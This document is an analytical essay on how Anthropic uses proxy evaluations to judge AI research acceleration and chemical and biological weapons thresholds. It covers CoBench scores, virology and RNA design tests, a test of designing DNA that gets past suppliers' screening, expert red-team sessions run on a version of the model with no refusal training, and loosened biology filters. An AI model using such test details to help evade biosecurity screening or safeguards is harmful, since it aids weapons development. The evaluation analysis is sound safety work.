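By August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements between models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One test Anthropic now reported was CoBench, in which a model has to find the underlying causes of problems that had come up inside the company and that its staff had solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose so that the rest would still be difficult for its best models.

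Thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5, and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use. Anthropic thought a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Researchers must diagnose problems, so a low enough score could rule out full substitution. But nobody can check the 85% figure until such a model exists. Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had removed the problems that were easiest for Mythos Preview, so differences of a few points may mean little.

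Anthropic's policy also measures acceleration directly. A model reaches the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This measure answers part of METR's objection, because research can double in speed while people still do much of it. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning. It most fears a feedback loop in which automated research has the same effect as multiplying computing power by a factor of a thousand to ten billion within a year.

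In August Anthropic said its research was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. It also said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and systems, Benzinga reports. The two statements are compatible. If programming took up 40% of the work and AI made it five times faster, the work as a whole would go only about 1.5 times as fast.

They are harder to reconcile with the February staff survey, in which the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. Either staff had overestimated the benefit, as METR's research would suggest, or they lost much of it waiting for experiments, computing power and other people's decisions.

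To apply the test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which it can't observe. It tracks progress with a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to thezvi, Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend, but Anthropic did not believe that AI assistance had caused the jump. If Anthropic was wrong, AI had already sped up progress more than it thought.

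Anthropic would also probably need several months of data to distinguish a sustained doubling in the pace of progress from noise. Thezvi equates 1.5 points on Anthropic's index with about a month of progress, so one month at twice the normal pace would put the company about 1.5 points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That is roughly the difference between Mythos 5 and Model 2, which had wide error bars according to The Next Web.

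Because of this delay, the test is most informative about models that Anthropic's researchers have already used for some time. In September, the company used it in the system card for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, reporting that it had seen no sustained doubling it could credit to AI. Anthropic can use past progress to show that earlier models did not double the pace, but it needs other evidence to show that a new one won't.

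*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on the report's security findings, gives Anthropic's new rating for automated research as "low", with "noticeably less conviction" than before. The post treats the rating as unchanged, but it was "very low" in February.

### One company and many fields

The result of an acceleration test depends on where the research happens. Anthropic employs many skilled AI researchers, so a model that could do a good researcher's work might help it less than it would help an organisation with plenty of computing power and few experts. The threat model includes a government using AI to build a lead over the rest of the world, and such a government might gain more from the model than Anthropic does. In that case, the speed-up at Anthropic would not be an upper limit.

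CoBench has a similar limitation, since all its problems come from one company. It may be a good test of whether Claude can replace Anthropic's own researchers, but a laboratory that designs batteries has different problems. Evaluators can draw conclusions about battery research from a low score only if AI research is automated before battery research.

The August interviews offer some initial support for that order, though they provide estimates, not upper limits. They are most convincing for fields such as robotics and biotechnology, where physical work slows everyone down. The order is most doubtful in fields where AI can easily check its own results, and cyberwarfare is the clearest example on Anthropic's list. Evaluators could measure how much AI speeds up cyber research and compare that with the speedup in AI research at the same date. If cyber research were ahead, it would need its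 own proxy, but AI research might still serve as the proxy for slower, more physical fields.

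## Biological tests as the stand-in for chemical and biological weapons

AI developers usually assess chemical and biological weapons together, but most of their tests are about biology. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic used seven kinds of test to assess the risk from these weapons. Six were purely biological, and three chemists took part in the seventh. A developer that relies on such evidence uses biology as a proxy for chemistry, much as Anthropic uses AI research as a proxy for robotics.

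### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, get and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

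Anthropic's description of the second threat changed during the year. In February it described moderately resourced attackers, including teams with expert backing, who create novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy introduced the test of whether a model can replace specialists, and that Anthropic called this change a clarification.

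The wording matters for a model that makes an expert team much faster without replacing anyone on it. In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced attackers produce novel weapons. By June it thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. So a model can become considerably more dangerous before it reaches the threshold.

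The table shows which tests inform each threshold and how Mythos 5.1 did.

| Test | Threshold | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | CB-1 | 0.81 and 0.87 (above 0.80 is notable) |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.58 (experts average 0.221) |
| Getting DNA designs past suppliers' screening | CB-1 | Met all criteria for 1 pathogen in 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people |
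| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Beat a specialised protein model |
| Sessions with experts and non-experts | Both | No expert rated it equal to a world-leading expert |
| Exercise in defending a crop from disease | Both | Generalist biologists nearly matched specialists |

Mythos 5.1 passed the planning tasks and the virology questions, so those tests can no longer rule out that it has crossed the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident either way, and treats the model as if it had crossed it.

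Companies that make DNA to order check the orders for dangerous sequences, and the DNA screening test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets through. Mythos 5.1 did badly on it, but Anthropic says the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that would not work in a laboratory. If the grader rejects valid approaches, a low score cannot bound the model's ability. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

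Anthropic had also raised its threshold for "high concern". In June, a model met it by beating every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, a model had to do this for all ten, although an attacker needs only one.

### Whether biology covers chemistry

Developers define this hazard family differently. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the protections it introduced with Opus 4 were meant to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's two current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating, and the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a research subject but sets no capability thresholds for them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework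 puts all four kinds of weapon in one category.

Developers may assess a broad category of risk with narrow tests. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, the training covered biology but not chemistry. Google tested an early Gemini model more broadly. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) describe how the company asked experts to judge the model's answers to 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They complain that developers use such different tasks and criteria that nobody can properly compare the results.

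Anthropic gives two reasons for concentrating on biology. A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, so the worst outcome is unusually severe. The materials have also become easier to get, because synthetic DNA is cheaper and suppliers sell standard kits and equipment. A lack of knowledge is therefore a larger part of what stops an attacker. Expert testing is expensive, and these are good reasons to spend most of the testing budget on biology.

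But the first reason ranks weapons by the damage they could do, and the second is about how biology has changed over time. Neither shows that a model will learn to help with biological weapons before it learns to help with chemical ones. To rule out significant help with chemical weapons using only biological tests, a developer needs to know that any model able to give such help could also give significant help with a biological weapon.

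History gives some reason to doubt this. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to cause mass deaths with biological agents, but killed people with the nerve agent sarin. If chemical weapons are generally easier to make, a model might be able to guide someone through making one before it could do the same for a biological weapon. But the thresholds concern how much a model adds, and it may add less in chemistry than in biology if a would-be chemical attacker can already find enough help elsewhere.

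The expert sessions with Mythos 5.1 provide a little direct evidence. Anthropic asked the experts to rate the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. Three chemists are too few to establish which subject the model is better at, but their ratings do not support the assumption that chemistry lags behind biology.

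For known weapons, Anthropic does not need that assumption, because it already treats its recent models as able to help with both chemical and biological weapons. It still rules out CB-2, but neither of its automated tests for novel weapons involves chemistry. Its argument relies largely on the model's general weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement, which would probably hold back chemical research too. There is much less direct evidence about chemistry. None of the three chemists rated the model as equal to the world's best, but if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence limit would still allow for up to 63% of such experts doing so.

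Anthropic could narrow this gap fairly cheaply by inviting more chemists. It already runs an organic chemistry benchmark, which it reports under general scientific ability. Comparing progress on that benchmark with progress in biology might show whether models are moving ahead in chemistry, though it would not measure help with weapons.

Anthropic has separate safeguards for chemistry. It held no chemical weapons sessions for Sonnet 5, but said it monitored use of the model for chemical risks and blocked high-priority weapons content that had no legitimate use. The biological filters on Fable, the public version of Mythos, are much broader. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests these filters blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked dual-use work such as virology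 and toxicology.

Anthropic has since loosened the filters again. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

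Evaluators have to test the chemical filters separately, because failing to get past the biological filters is no evidence that the chemical ones work. Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so a filter that blocks only unmistakable weapons requests may let through questions that would help an attacker. The safeguards could then be weakest for chemistry, even though biological weapons could do the most damage.

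### Harmless design tasks

For its CB-2 tests, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on design problems whose answers are harmless.

In one test, a model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score measured in a laboratory, but no explanation of what the score means. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as highly as possible. This requires some of the same skills as designing a dangerous sequence. Dyno has not published the data, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

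Since 2018 Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology and told them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Anthropic gave each model a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and ran it eight times. Anthropic defined two levels of notable performance, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score.

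Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile on design and the 90th percentile on prediction. One of its eight runs predicted the scores better than any of the 57 people had. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the US job market on tasks of this type and length.

The other task uses a harmless virus that carries treatments in gene therapy. A model has to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of the virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Mythos 5.1, using only its own reasoning, did better than a straightforward use of a specialised protein model. No people have done this task for comparison.

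Anthropic describes success on each task as a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design novel sequences or predict their properties. But a chemical such as a nerve agent has no genetic sequence to design, and people developing a biological weapon could have a specialised program or their own scientists design the sequence. A failure would therefore rule out only the routes that require the model to design it.

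The RNA task also leaves out information that a real designer would have. A model that knows what it is designing can use published research on similar sequences, so it might fail the anonymous version and still do well on a real one. A failure on the anonymous version would therefore not be reassuring, even though other parts of real design are surely harder than a two-hour exercise.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose better proxies for dangerous tasks. Evaluators would measure how similar tasks are, then check whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks before drawing conclusions about the dangerous one. Their example standard is that the proxy should account for more than 25% of the variation in the other scores. This would rule out proxies that predict almost nothing. But a proxy that barely met the standard would leave nearly three-quarters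 of the variation unexplained, so some models could do far better on the dangerous task than their proxy scores suggested. To use the method for a bound, evaluators would have to study the largest of these underestimates.

### The decision about Mythos 5.1

Because Mythos 5.1 had done well on the automated CB-2 tests, Anthropic based its decision mainly on what people found when they worked with the model.

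One exercise used defence as a safe stand-in for attack. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably distinguish them from the other teams' plans, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

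Generalists with Mythos 5.1 came close to specialists, which is some evidence, though not strong, against the claim that the model cannot replace scarce experts. All five teams had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it contributed, and the graders judged written plans. The specialists also noticed a conflict between two lines of defence that the model had not mentioned, an advantage the scores only partly reflected.

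In the weapons sessions, the experts found the model very good at reviewing scientific literature and planning logistics. But it rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design no matter how they prompted it. It presented optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew the subject tended to catch these mistakes, but others carried them forward.

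Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses kept the model below CB-2. The argument is more convincing for a team of generalists than for one with strong scientists, who could correct many of the model's errors. Anthropic replies that catching these errors takes significant expertise, so the team would still need people who are hard to recruit. That is plausible, but it depends on how rare the expertise is, and a scientist may not need to be among the best in the world to find a wrong figure.

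To avoid refusals, the experts generally worked with an earlier version of the model that had no training against harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were "somewhat more pronounced" than those of the finished model. The tests may therefore have understated what the released model can do, which is the more dangerous kind of error when the aim is to rule out a capability. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but says the difference between the versions modestly reduced its confidence.

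Outside researchers reviewed the published evidence in September and agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. But they thought the decision relied too heavily on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the evaluations, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers wanted more experts and new automated tests, because evaluations that take a lot of expert time may not keep up with faster progress. As far as they knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

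They also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too small a computing budget on the RNA task. A million tokens cost about $50, while they estimated that a suitable scientist would earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

Anthropic's results make this objection plausible. In another version of the task, Anthropic gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and the reports from eight earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Anthropic changed several conditions at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the larger budget. A better score might not have changed the decision, since Anthropic was no longer relying on this task to rule out CB-2. The small budget would matter more if a future model seemed to fail the task.

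The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of independent checks. METR had examined the model's ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no similar outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Dyno had graded the RNA task, and the company Frontier Design Group had helped run the crop exercise, but neither role included checking whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion. The reviewers suggested letting an outside assessor see the confidential data and ask follow-up questions, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

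I agree with the priority they gave this.

The decision depended on subjective ratings and session records that the public cannot see, interpreted by a company with a product to release. Help Net Security reports that AISI, Frontier Design and METR all tested the successor model, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. More outside testing is an improvement, but it resolves the objection only if somebody also checks the conclusion about weapons.

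### Novices in a laboratory

Even the sessions with experts produced only written plans. Anthropic calls its text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because real attackers also need materials, persistence and practical skill to carry out a plan.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, and everyone did surprisingly well. The trial had too few people, and its tasks were too simple, to show much about AI or the difficulty of laboratory work.

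The randomised trial of 153 novices, published in 2026, was a much better test. Of the participants with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. The researchers also estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have lowered that chance somewhat or more than doubled it.

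So few people finished that the comparison of completion rates is weak evidence. Even if the models had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. The estimate for single tasks is more informative, but small effects can compound over successive tasks. If the models multiplied the chance of success on each of five successive tasks by 1.4, the chance of completing all five would rise about 5.4-fold. If they multiplied it by 0.74, the chance would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

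Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant difference check whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, and give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. By that standard, the interval rules out a dangerous uplift on a typical task, at least for these novices and models, though it does not rule out a doubling.

The trial is consistent with using the written tests as bounds. By September 2025 Claude had comfortably beaten experts on the virology questions with images, yet access to models from around that time did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. A high score therefore poorly predicts what a novice can do with a model's help. But a bounding proxy supports a conclusion only when a model fails it, and these models had passed.

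The trial also does not show that later models are safe. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with only the internet, whereas its own trial with Opus 4 found a large one. Later models might similarly make a large difference to laboratory work, or that work might stay difficult for reasons that written advice cannot fix. Only a new trial with current models could distinguish these possibilities.

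### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye when a reaction is ready, and tricks that written protocols leave out. If it is a strong barrier, a novice with perfect instructions will still fail, and a model could pass every written test and still be of little use to an amateur. The trial of 153 novices fits this view, since more than nine in ten participants in both groups did not finish.

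Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify the elements that make a technical project succeed, and argue that language models can describe them in words. Three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

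The conversations show that the guidance was available, but not that a novice could follow it. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can master difficult practical work, but it is a single success and involved chemistry rather than living cells. It may be stronger evidence for more chemistry testing by developers than for the claim that tacit knowledge is unimportant in biology.

Brent and McKelvey could reply that volunteers in a trial are less determined than an attacker willing to spend years practising, and the trial's results can't refute this. Anthropic is between the two sides. It thought its eight-person pilot suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people believe, but wanted a larger study before drawing a firm conclusion.

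A developer can cite tacit knowledge as a barrier only for attackers who lack it. Some science graduates in CB-1 have already worked in laboratories, and a CB-2 team could hire experienced technicians. For those attackers, the developer needs evidence that the model cannot supply the knowledge they still lack.
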